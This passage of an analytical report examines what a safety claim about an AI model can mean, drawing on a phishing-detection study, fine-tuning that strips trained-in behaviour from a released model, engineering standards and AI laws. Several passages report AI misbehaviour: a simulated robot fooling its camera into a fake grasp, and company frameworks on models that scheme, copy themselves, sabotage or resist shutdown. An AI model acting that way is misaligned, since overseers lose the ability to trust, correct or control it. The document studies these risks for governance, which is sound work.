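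OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of phishing emails when its instructions described a security-focused assistant that should err on the side of caution. The same model missed 97% when its instructions described an assistant to a busy executive and discouraged "excessive verification". The cautious version also blocked more than 80% of legitimate mail, so neither version would make a good product. On average, the 11 models tested let through 7% of phishing emails and blocked 57% of legitimate mail under the cautious instructions, compared with 55% and 26% under the executive-assistant ones.

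The system prompt, the standing instructions a system's builder gives the model, probably explains most of GPT-4o-mini's range, but perhaps not all of it. Litvak attributes the whole range to the system prompt, although the request that came with each email also changed. One version asked whether the message could be phishing, and another asked the model to handle it efficiently. Litvak varied the system prompt and the request separately on two Gemini models. A security-minded system prompt raised detection by 32 percentage points on one and 37 on the other, while a security-minded request raised it by 1 and 11.

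The models' results looked much better with a more specific instruction to check whether the sender's address and the link used the same internet domain. GPT-4o-mini then caught 94% of phishing emails and blocked only 4% of legitimate ones. However, an attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the address and the link. The test set included 73 emails of this kind, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30% of them.

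The 4% figure also depended on the test set, in which 98% of legitimate emails linked to the sender's own domain. Real emails often link to shared documents and video calls on other companies' sites. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 legitimate emails with links to other domains. A safety figure for an email agent therefore depends on what attackers do and what ordinary mail looks like, as well as on the instructions.

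Litvak's percentages are a poor guide to current products because the study used invented emails, made half of them phishing, which is far more than in a normal inbox, and left out the checks on a sender's identity that real email services perform. Still, a swing that large is hard to dismiss. It also matters commercially, since a company can build several products on one model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and a test of one product may provide little information about another.

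### When other people change the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control the model or the setting in which it is used. Jeremy Howard, who co-wrote an early paper on fine-tuning general-purpose language models, thinks this rules out any assurance about a released model's safety. His *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes releasing a model, which means giving others its weights and code, from deploying it in a running system. Howard concludes that models are neither safe nor unsafe, because harm can occur only when someone uses the weights. But a released model can be a reason for concern before anyone uses it, just as a homeowner has reason to worry if a burglar has a copy of the house key.

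Howard has a better argument in *Politicians can’t change math* (2024). Anyone who has the weights can change them, and changing them changes how the model behaves. Since a developer cannot stop this, Howard argues, it cannot give an assurance that nobody will use the released model to cause harm. The target was SB 1047, which California's governor later vetoed. On Howard's account, it would have made developers swear that a model had no hazardous capability even after others had changed up to 25% of its weights. (In the earlier essay, Howard describes the limit as 25% of the original training computation, which is a very different allowance.)

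Howard's evidence is a version of Qwen 2, a Chinese model with published weights. Its developers had trained it to give answers acceptable to the Chinese government, including that Taiwan has never been a country. Others fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time to produce Dolphin, which described Taiwan as a sovereign state whose status is disputed. The original also called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a lie, while Dolphin described the camps and former detainees' accounts of torture. By the Chinese government's standard the model had become less safe, though many others would call it improved.

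This demonstration covers only a few political questions and is more than two years old, so it doesn't justify Howard's broader statement that a few hours of fine-tuning on a modest computer can entirely change the behaviour of any model. It does show that trained-in behaviour can be easy to remove. One likely reason is that developers add this behaviour late. Howard wrote in 2024 that more than 99% of the computation usually went into the first stage of training. A year later, industry observers put the share of the later stages at 10 to 20%, but undoing a behaviour may still take much less computation than instilling it. Qwen 2's first-stage training data presumably included material about Xinjiang, so Dolphin's developers only had to change what the model would say. Training a model on a subject missing from its original data could take much more work.

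Howard calls the impossibility of an assurance "math", but the mathematics establishes less than that. Let F(m, c) be the set of models that someone could make from m by spending at most c on changes. A developer could then claim that:

for every m′ in F(m, c) and every s in S, R(m′, s, h*) ≤ t(h*)

With no limit on c, the claim cannot hold, because a person could overwrite every weight and produce a different model. If c is zero, the claim covers only the original model. For limits in between, it may be true of some models and false of others, much as a safe can resist a thief with hand tools for half an hour but not a thief with a cutting torch for a week. Howard is right that the claim would be very hard to support, since a tester can try only a few of the possible changes. A limit of 25% of the original computation might also make the claim too strict to be useful, because anyone with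 that much computation could train a fairly capable model from scratch, so the released weights might add little to the danger.

Howard also conflates the question of whether an altered model is still the same model with the question of who should be responsible for what it does. On a strict view, changing one weight creates a new model, so an assurance about the original remains as true as before but doesn't apply to the new one. On a looser view, Dolphin is still Qwen 2 because nearly all of its training was Qwen's, so a claim about Qwen 2 has to cover Dolphin too.

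Neither view settles who is responsible. Howard compares SB 1047 to a law that makes a microwave manufacturer promise that its ovens will be harmless even after someone modifies them by up to 25%. That seems unfair if an owner has to rebuild the oven to make it dangerous, but much fairer if the switch that cuts the power when the door opens comes off with a fingernail. Fairness here depends on how easy the change was and whether the maker could have foreseen it, and has little to do with whether the result is still the same oven. Lawmakers could therefore hold developers responsible for easy and predictable alterations without deciding what counts as the same model. They could also adopt one of Howard's suggestions and hold developers responsible for other people's use of a model only while it remains unchanged.

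Howard (2024), in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, prefers to regulate deployed systems. Howard admits that this would only prevent accidents by people trying to obey the law, and would not stop someone who meant to do harm with a released model. Howard sees this as the downside of giving the public access to powerful models, and thinks lawmakers should choose openly between access and control.

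### Regulating the company

Deciding where one model ends and another begins is a problem for regulators even when the weights stay secret. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models, so a rule that requires a report on each new model has to specify which changes make a new one. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, propose avoiding the problem by regulating the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Such a company might have to report regularly on new dangerous capabilities or tendencies in any of its models or systems, however it divided them up.

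Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". They argue against rules based on models, partly because the usual measure, the amount of computation used in training, is out of date. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. OpenAI's small o1-mini, which took extra time to work through a problem before answering, was almost certainly trained with fewer, yet it outperformed many leading models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might own a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together. A company might also let a foreign government steal a training secret.

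This is a good argument about whom the law should cover, but it doesn't remove the need for claims about models. A company that reports a dangerous capability makes a claim about a particular model or system, and has to explain how it tested for the capability. The proposal also wouldn't cover the people Howard has in mind, since someone who fine-tunes a published model on a modest computer spends nowhere near $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread far beyond the largest companies, and say they have no very good answer if that happens. An article in Lawfare describes a related plan that the US executive branch is considering, for an industry body whose rules would bind all developers of the most advanced AI.

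### Differences between models that persist

People who build systems still have to choose a model. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, say that safety is at least as much a property of systems as of models. Even so, they call the safety of the underlying model "crucial" and urge builders to consult safety benchmarks when they choose one. Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay against treating safety as a model property, is among their co-authors. Their advice is useful only if some differences between models remain when the user and the instructions change. For models a and b, the simplest such difference would be:

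R(a, s, h) < R(b, s, h) for every s in S

A buyer could use this comparison without first agreeing on an acceptance threshold.

The ranking of models in *Safe for Whom?* is weak evidence that one model gives safer advice than another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 for every kind of user, and GPT-5 scored at least as high as Gemini. But the gap between the best and worst models was never more than 0.5 points, while the gap between users of low and high vulnerability was at least 2.3. The order was also likely to stay the same across users because the rater scored the same answers each time. Moreover, the rater and the top-scoring model both came from OpenAI. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* used a Google model to rate ChatGPT's answers so that the rater and the rated model would come from different companies.

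In Litvak's study, some models' rankings reversed when their instructions changed. Across six general sets of instructions, from cautious to permissive, GPT-4o-mini caught 33% of phishing emails on average, the lowest of the 11 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 97%, the highest. When told to compare domains, GPT-4o-mini caught 94% and Sonnet 90%. The claim that Sonnet is better at spotting phishing therefore doesn't hold under every instruction in the study.

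A narrower claim does hold for Sonnet, which missed fewer than one in five of these phishing emails under each of the six general sets of instructions. Its miss rate averaged 3.1% across the six, so the rates add up to 18.6% and none can be higher than that. The same claim is false of GPT-4o-mini, which missed 97% under one set. But the claim covers only missed phishing, and Sonnet also blocked 70% of legitimate mail on average, which few offices would tolerate.

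Models also differ in how strongly they react to the same change in instructions. When Litvak told models they could block a suspicious email even if its domains matched, GPT-4o-mini blocked 8% of legitimate mail and Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 68%. Litvak attributes such differences to a disposition that each model has regardless of its instructions. Haiku was also overcautious under the general instructions, blocking 81% of legitimate mail on average, but it blocked only 7% under one narrower instruction. The disposition therefore matters when choosing a model, but its effect varies with the instructions.

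The models also varied in how well they resisted attackers who used matching domains. The instruction to compare domains left eight of the 11 models 26 to 69 percentage points worse at catching these emails than at catching ordinary phishing. Alibaba's Qwen 3 caught 95% of them, almost the same as its rate for ordinary phishing, and it also resisted these attacks under the other nine sets of instructions. Litvak attributes this to Qwen considering several warning signs at once. Part of the explanation may be that Qwen tends to flag email of any kind, because it blocked 43% of legitimate mail even with the best of the specialised instructions.

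A safety claim about a model is better supported if it gives the worst result over a stated range of users and instructions, along with the loss in usefulness, than if it gives an average score from one setup. If the developer publishes the weights, the range also has to include versions that someone could make by altering the model with up to a stated amount of effort. Even then, the claim covers only the settings in that range, and good behaviour learned in some situations may not carry over to others. GPT-4o-mini's worst result came from a few sentences about a busy executive, which a customer could easily have written without thinking about phishing.

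## How engineers describe the safety of a part whose use is not yet known

A company that sells access to a model seldom knows what instructions its customers will write. Similarly, makers of valves, computer chips and electric motors often finish a part before anyone has designed the machine it will go into. Engineers and lawmakers have found several ways to make safety claims about such parts, even though a well-known principle of safety engineering seems to rule out such claims.

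### Leveson's principle and the loss of Ariane 5

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from the way parts work together. An inspector cannot tell whether a chemical plant is acceptably safe by examining one valve, and Leveson calls statements about the valve's safety "meaningless" without information about its context. She had already applied the principle to software in *Safety as a System Property* (1995), writing that safety "does not even exist as a concept" for a piece of software alone. For example, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, gave patients fatal overdoses. The older Therac-20 contained the same error but harmed nobody because it had separate hardware to block an overdose.

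The European rocket Ariane 5, an even clearer case, exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement and ran almost the same software as on Ariane 4. One of the unit's calculations was useful only before lift-off. Engineers had let it keep running into the flight so that they could quickly restart an Ariane 4 countdown after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989.

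The calculation converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, which made the rocket veer sharply and break up.

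Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software causes losses when it does exactly what its developers intended but that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. Accidents also usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings. The Ariane 5 accident fits both descriptions, and no component had worn out or broken.

The Ariane 5 inquiry board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limitations. A declaration such as "This unit works as long as the horizontal value stays below 32,767" is a claim about the part, and it would have been true or false before anyone chose a rocket. Engineers had found seven numbers in the unit's software that might not fit their format, and they protected four. They left the other three alone because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small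 enough. The source code did not explain this decision. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

Leveson's own distinctions allow such a claim. *Engineering a Safer World* defines reliability as a property of a component, namely the probability that it will meet its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can combine a reliability claim with an argument that a part meeting its specification will keep a particular harm rare in a stated range of systems. The principle excludes safety claims that leave out the range. General-purpose models lack a full specification, as Manheim pointed out, but a developer could still write one for a single behaviour, such as refusing to explain how to make a named poison.

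*Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (Leveson and Weiss, 2004) argues that engineers should record the assumptions behind software, and the reasons for its design, before anyone reuses it. It describes an attempt to use satellite-navigation receivers made for aircraft in spacecraft. Some design faults had not appeared on flights lasting minutes or hours but could appear on much longer space missions. The receivers' documentation left out the assumptions behind their design, perhaps because no one thought of flight length as an assumption until someone proposed a much longer flight.

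### Parts certified before anyone has chosen a vehicle

Carmakers buy many of their parts from suppliers. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, includes a procedure for a part that does not yet belong to any particular vehicle, known as a "safety element out of context". Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, apply it to software that moves the lifting arm of a construction machine to a preset position. In simplified form, the procedure has four steps:

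1. The supplier assumes a use. It describes an imagined machine, including how the part connects to the rest and what could go wrong. A late command, for example, might let the arm swing too far.
2. The supplier derives requirements from that description, such as stopping the arm if a command arrives late.
3. The supplier builds the part and verifies that it meets the requirements under the assumed conditions.
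4. The buyer checks that the assumptions are true of the real machine.

The result is a conditional promise, which Šljivo and colleagues call a contract. It pairs a set of assumptions, A, with a guarantee, G:

for every setting s that satisfies A, the part provides G

The assumptions define a range of settings, just as S does in a safety claim about a model. Some assumptions must hold in every machine that uses the part, while others support guarantees that apply only to certain configurations. For instance, how accurately the arm is positioned may depend on the machine's physical properties.

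The buyer must do much of the work. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* lists four tasks: comparing the assumptions with the real system, comparing the requirements, verifying that the part runs correctly on the chosen hardware, and testing it in place. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, likewise makes the system builder responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption.

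The procedure can work even for a very general part. The operating system Linux runs on phones, web servers and supercomputers, and nobody could list all its uses. In 2025, Red Hat, a software company, announced that its version for cars had been certified as a safety element out of context, at the second-lowest of the standard's four levels. The certificate applies only to named hardware and selected parts of the operating system, and customers must use Red Hat's signed files instead of compiling their own. According to CentOS, a related open-source project, carmakers still have to certify their own use of the software.

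In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe a flat electric motor for cars that one of them advised on. A car might have one motor in each wheel, one at each rear wheel, a single motor on the rear axle, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. The layout can change the effect of a fault, since a motor that stops at one wheel might pull the car sideways, while a motor that drives a whole axle affects both wheels. McDermid and colleagues found that covering all the possible uses was more complex than analysing an actual design.

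This experience partly supports Ng's motor analogy, because the engineers struggled with even a few layouts in one kind of machine. But their difficulty was the number of cases, and they knew what they would have to show in each. A supplier could reduce the work by selling the motor only for use on rear axles.

### Can anyone list a model's assumptions?

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that AI developers supply similar documents with their models, stating the assumptions behind each claim and the customer's obligations. Some of this would be straightforward. For example, a developer could state how often its model misses phishing emails and specify that the figure applies only if customers do not discourage the model from checking messages, as the executive-assistant instructions did in Litvak's study.

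The list of assumptions is much harder to complete for a trained model. The Ariane engineers had at least considered the value that later led to the loss of their rocket. Nobody may have thought of the equivalent limits of a trained model, because the assumptions of such systems are encoded in their data, as *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) points out. Litvak discovered the effect of the executive-assistant instructions by trying them, and nobody can rule out that a few different sentences would do more damage.

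However, to make a particular guarantee, a developer needs to know only the conditions that guarantee depends on, not every condition under which its model works well. Sometimes there are few of them. The bank's chatbot could be guaranteed not to reveal other customers' records because the model had never received them. Guarantees about how a model will use knowledge it does have usually depend on more complicated conditions.

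Malicious users create a further problem. ISO 26262 is mainly about malfunctions, and a carmaker has good reasons to respect a supplier's assumptions, but someone who wants to misuse a model can benefit from violating its developer's assumptions. A developer might reasonably assume that a business customer will keep a filter on, particularly if the contract requires it, but it cannot assume that every user will be honest. If the developer publishes the weights, there may be no business customer to carry out any checks.

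Developers also omit assumptions they could easily state. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or roughly, to secretly work against its developers. The outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. DeepMind wrote that the safety case applied to internal deployment, but gave few details about which teams would use the model, for what, and under what oversight. These gaps concern the company's own staff and software, so they do not show that a list of assumptions is impossible to write.

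### Stating where a system should work

Designers of self-driving cars describe the conditions in which a car is meant to drive itself, called its operational design domain. It might include motorways in clear weather but exclude city streets and snow. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf proposes that risk assessments for AI should start from a similar description. Without one, Khlaaf argues, a general-purpose model has so many applications that evaluating its risk is "intractable".

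Khlaaf's template starts with the field of application and gives 17 examples, from conservation to law. It also covers the people involved, the places where faults or attacks could enter, groups at risk of discrimination, and assets such as data and equipment. A company would assess each intended use separately. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. On this view, it would be unproductive to insist on an evaluation for every conceivable task before doing anything else.

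Calling something "intractable" is a weaker criticism than calling it "meaningless". The proposal suits deployers well. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes, for example, can specify who reads the summaries, what languages the notes are in and what happens when a summary is wrong. The proposal suits the model's developer less well, because the developer would have to assess thousands of uses or tell customers that most of them are outside the domain.

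A stated domain of use has little effect unless something enforces it. A self-driving car can often detect heavy rain or the end of a motorway, then slow down or hand over control. A conversation with a bank's chatbot can drift from loans to tax fraud without crossing such a clear boundary. Engineers have ways to detect inputs that differ from a model's training data, but a forbidden question may look ordinary. Someone who wants help with a weapon can also ask a chatbot meant only for homework.

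Khlaaf argues that even when several fields share a risk, its sources and consequences can differ from field to field. This seems right for biased advice, which can keep one person from getting a job and another from getting a loan. It is less convincing for instructions that would let a user make a nerve agent, because the victims would be in the same danger whether the instructions came from a homework tutor or a legal assistant. For harms like this, a developer can do one assessment that every deployer can use.

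### Use and misuse that a maker can foresee

Product law generally limits a maker's responsibility to uses and misuses that the maker could reasonably foresee. For example, a furniture company should expect people to stand on its chairs, even if it tells them not to.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends this approach to software, including AI. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, this use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse caused by a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after its release and the foreseeable effects of other products used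 with it.

Under the directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable if the component makes the finished product defective. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on a manufacturer's responsibilities, which may be relevant to companies that fine-tune someone else's model. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply without any commercial activity.

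Limiting the question to foreseeable uses suits general-purpose products because nobody has to list every use beforehand. After an injury, a court can ask whether the maker should have anticipated what the user did. But a widely used chatbot receives almost every kind of request, and its developer can learn about them from its own records. The limit may therefore exclude very few uses, and courts would still have to decide how much safety people have a right to expect. The standard is also of limited help to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because courts apply it later, to particular injuries.

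Korzekwa (2023) makes a more basic objection in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, which is that rules modelled on product safety assume most harm happens after release, but an advanced AI system could do harm during development. The break-in at Hugging Face later confirmed this. Korzekwa also doubts that anyone can reliably judge a finished system from its behaviour in tests. In one experiment, a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding it. A test can mislead in this way even if the system has a narrow range of uses.

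### Chemicals and intrinsic hazard

Chemical regulators distinguish the harm a substance can cause from the harm it is likely to cause in use. Under a United Nations system that many countries have adopted, suppliers classify a substance by its intrinsic hazards, regardless of its use. For poisoning by mouth, the category usually depends on the dose expected to kill half of a group of test animals. If that dose is 5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight, the substance belongs in category 1, the most toxic. Category 4 covers doses above 300 and up to 2,000 milligrams per kilogram. The risk also depends on exposure, so a category 4 poison in a drinks bottle, where a child might swallow a fatal dose, could be more dangerous than a category 1 poison in a sealed vessel.

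Even an intrinsic hazard is measured under specific conditions, including a dose, a kind of animal and a route into the body. Toxicologists agreed on these conditions to compare substances. AI developers could do the same for some capabilities, for instance by reporting how many flawed programs in a standard set a model can break into with a given budget and set of tools. This would provide some information about the model before anyone had chosen a use for it.

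EU law also generally requires a company that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes a year of a substance classified as hazardous to describe the conditions in which people can use it safely. A customer whose use is not covered can ask the supplier to add it or, in many cases, assess the risk itself. This resembles the arrangement for car parts, except that the hazard class remains informative when the supplier has missed a use.

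A model's capabilities are less stable than the toxicity of a chemical such as methanol, because a model may do much better with new instructions, more tools, more time or some fine-tuning. Developers would therefore have to repeat their tests and state how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities. Knowing a model's capabilities also isn't enough to determine its risk. McDermid and colleagues consider a model that can acquire resources to run more copies of itself. They argue that nobody can assess the benefit or risk without knowing the application, since the copies might make pictures of cats or look for signs of cancer.

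### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" safety for work on a general-purpose model before its application is known, such as testing its capabilities and trying to defeat its safeguards. "Downstream" safety is the older practice of analysing a system in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can push, because it touches frail people who may move unexpectedly. In a factory, the most important precaution for the same robot may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

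They would combine the two in a safety case made of separate modules. The developer's argument about its general-purpose model would support an argument about a version adapted for one purpose, and the deployer would then make the argument about the complete system. For this to work, the developer has to tell the deployer how the model tends to go wrong as well as how well it scores. For example, if the developer warns that performance may drop in surroundings unlike the training data, a company that trained a self-driving car in France could check whether German road signs differ in meaning or size. A difference in size would affect how far away the car can detect them.

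McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that turning a general warning into specific questions is still a research problem. In a chemical plant, engineers ask, for each flow, what would happen if it were missing, too strong or made of the wrong substance. They can do this because they know what the flow should be. Deviations are harder to define for a general-purpose model, which is another reason for developers to specify at least the behaviours they expect deployers to rely on.

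Some information can come only from the developer. Suppose one model makes a dangerous error once in 100 answers, and a second model that checks those answers misses one error in 100. If the misses are independent of the kind of error, one dangerous answer in 10,000 gets through. If both models share a blind spot, perhaps because they learned from the same data, the figure could be as high as one in 100. A deployer that buys the two models under different brand names may have no way of knowing about the shared blind spot.

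Other risks extend beyond any single deployer. McDermid and colleagues consider what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed in the same way at once. An airline and a railway could each have a sound plan for losing its own system, but each plan could rely on the other company to carry stranded passengers. They suggest that national AI regulators look for such shared failures, while a maritime authority, for example, would assess an AI system that plans ships' voyages.

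National regulators would also cover people who use a general-purpose model directly, with no company adapting it for a particular purpose. Nobody downstream then checks the developer's assumptions or analyses the setting. The developer cannot do this for every user, but it can test for a few harms that would be serious whoever the user is.

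## Defining safety by named catastrophic outcomes

The main reply to the critics focuses on the few harms that would be serious no matter who the user is. It replaces "this model is safe" with "this model does not cause or enable X", where X is specific enough for someone else to check, such as a nerve-agent attack that kills more than 50 people. Naming X fixes the harm, h*, but whoever makes the claim must still specify the range of settings and the acceptance threshold. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written definitions of this kind, with differences in wording that affect which dangers count.

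### How the laws define the harm

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had two definitions at different stages. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), under the March 2024 draft a model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause a disaster that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a model of that class (roughly, the largest models then foreseeable). This was a test of uplift, the improvement in a person's chance of causing harm compared with other available means. The definition included capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model.

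The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used the term "critical harm" for harms that a model had "caused or materially enabled". It kept the comparison with other means of causing harm only in an exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

After the veto, the governor convened a working group. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put that group's recommendations into law. SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" by the size of an incident and by what the model does in it. The model must do at least one of these things:

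- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's original RAISE Act, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used a different test. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53. The amended version, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies SB 53's definition almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

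The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, requires every company that signs it to assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

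| Text | Size of harm | Link to the model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 draft | Mass casualties from a weapon, $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or autonomous crimes, or a comparable threat | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model | Harms almost as easy to cause by other means |
| SB 1047 as passed | As in the draft, but mass casualties also count for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes | "Caused or materially enabled" | Information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere |
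| RAISE Act, 2025 version | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | "Caused or materially enabled", with a stricter test if another person did the harm | Harms by another person that fail the stricter test |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Materially contribute" | Information available elsewhere in substantially similar form, lawful federal activity, lost share value |
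| EU AI Act | "Significant impact" on the EU market, with no figure | Risk "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models | Risks that do not depend on those capabilities |

SB 1047 did not specify how many deaths count as "mass casualties". SB 53 gives a number, but it covers less of the danger from hacking. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. If a criminal directed a model step by step through such an attack and blacked out a city, the attack would seem to fall outside SB 53's definition, because a person was overseeing the model throughout. No human directed the break-in at Hugging Face, but it also seems to fall outside the definition, because nothing known about its consequences comes near the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

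The EU definition also depends on what other companies have built. A systemic risk must come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An older model could therefore stop posing a systemic risk in the legal sense once rivals overtook it, even if it was as useful to a terrorist as before.

### Duties about the model and duties about the developer

The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 came closest to requiring proof about a model. Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury, which explains Howard's complaint that developers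 would have to swear to it. But a developer that could not make the determination could still train and release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

Later versions shifted the emphasis to the developer's conduct. The June version required a developer's safety plan to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final bill required "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. A court can judge care from a company's records, even if experts disagree about what the model can do. But the final bill kept one rule about the model itself, which barred even a careful developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical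 harm. New York's 2025 version contained a similar ban.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no such ban. They require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. The companies set their own thresholds for when a capability is dangerous, so a company with a lax framework could follow it and still release a dangerous model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that an earlier version of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for later ones.

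One clause in both laws prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A court enforcing this clause would have to treat "our model poses no catastrophic risk" as a claim that can be false. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk specifies much of what the word "safe" leaves out, including the kind and size of the harm.

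The EU first classifies the model, then imposes duties on its provider. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might pass this mark within a few years. They had written the chapter with only 5 to 15 companies in mind. Providers must assess and mitigate the systemic risks, and under the Code they write their own criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. Although the Code assigns these risks to the model, providers must also consider the software and computing power that people are likely to use with it, and include versions with few or no safeguards.

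The Code even has a procedure for calling a model safe, but only "with regard to a systemic risk". A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences.
3. The provider knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

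A model could therefore be a safe reference for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. The procedure is weaker on how a model becomes a reference. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without a full assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Calling such a model "safe" relies partly on a lack of evidence that it is dangerous, which is the kind of reasoning Feynman criticised after the loss of Challenger.

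### The outcomes in company frameworks

Because SB 53 lets companies set the thresholds, much depends on what their frameworks cover. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, compares those of the leading developers. All of them track misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They differ more in how they describe a model that acts against its developer or without human direction:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework studies whether a model could and would "act to undermine safeguards placed on it". It also asks whether a model could survive, copy itself and acquire resources, either on instruction or on its own initiative.
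- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework considers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" what they are doing.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is concerned with catastrophic sabotage. For models with a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, it recommends that the whole industry require a strong argument that they will not carry it out.

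Most of these are hazards, whereas SB 53 counts deaths and damage. A model that copies itself onto another computer has not yet harmed anyone. It makes sense for companies to name the hazard, because a developer can test for copying in a laboratory but cannot stage a disaster with 50 casualties. They must then also show that controlling the hazard keeps the harm rare. The descriptions also mix what a model can do with what it tends to do. A model that copies itself when told to is able to do so, but that is little evidence of whether it would do so unprompted, which is the kind of behavior Anthropic's sabotage standard mostly covers.

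Singhal has a more basic objection, which is that these frameworks establish security and not safety. An international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines safety much as Habli does, with current social values determining which risks are tolerable. Computer security usually means enforcing a policy that the system's owner wrote. Singhal draws three contrasts between the two:

1. Society sets the standard for safety, while the owner sets the standard for security.
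2. Safety covers the whole system, including its users, while security often protects the boundary of one component.
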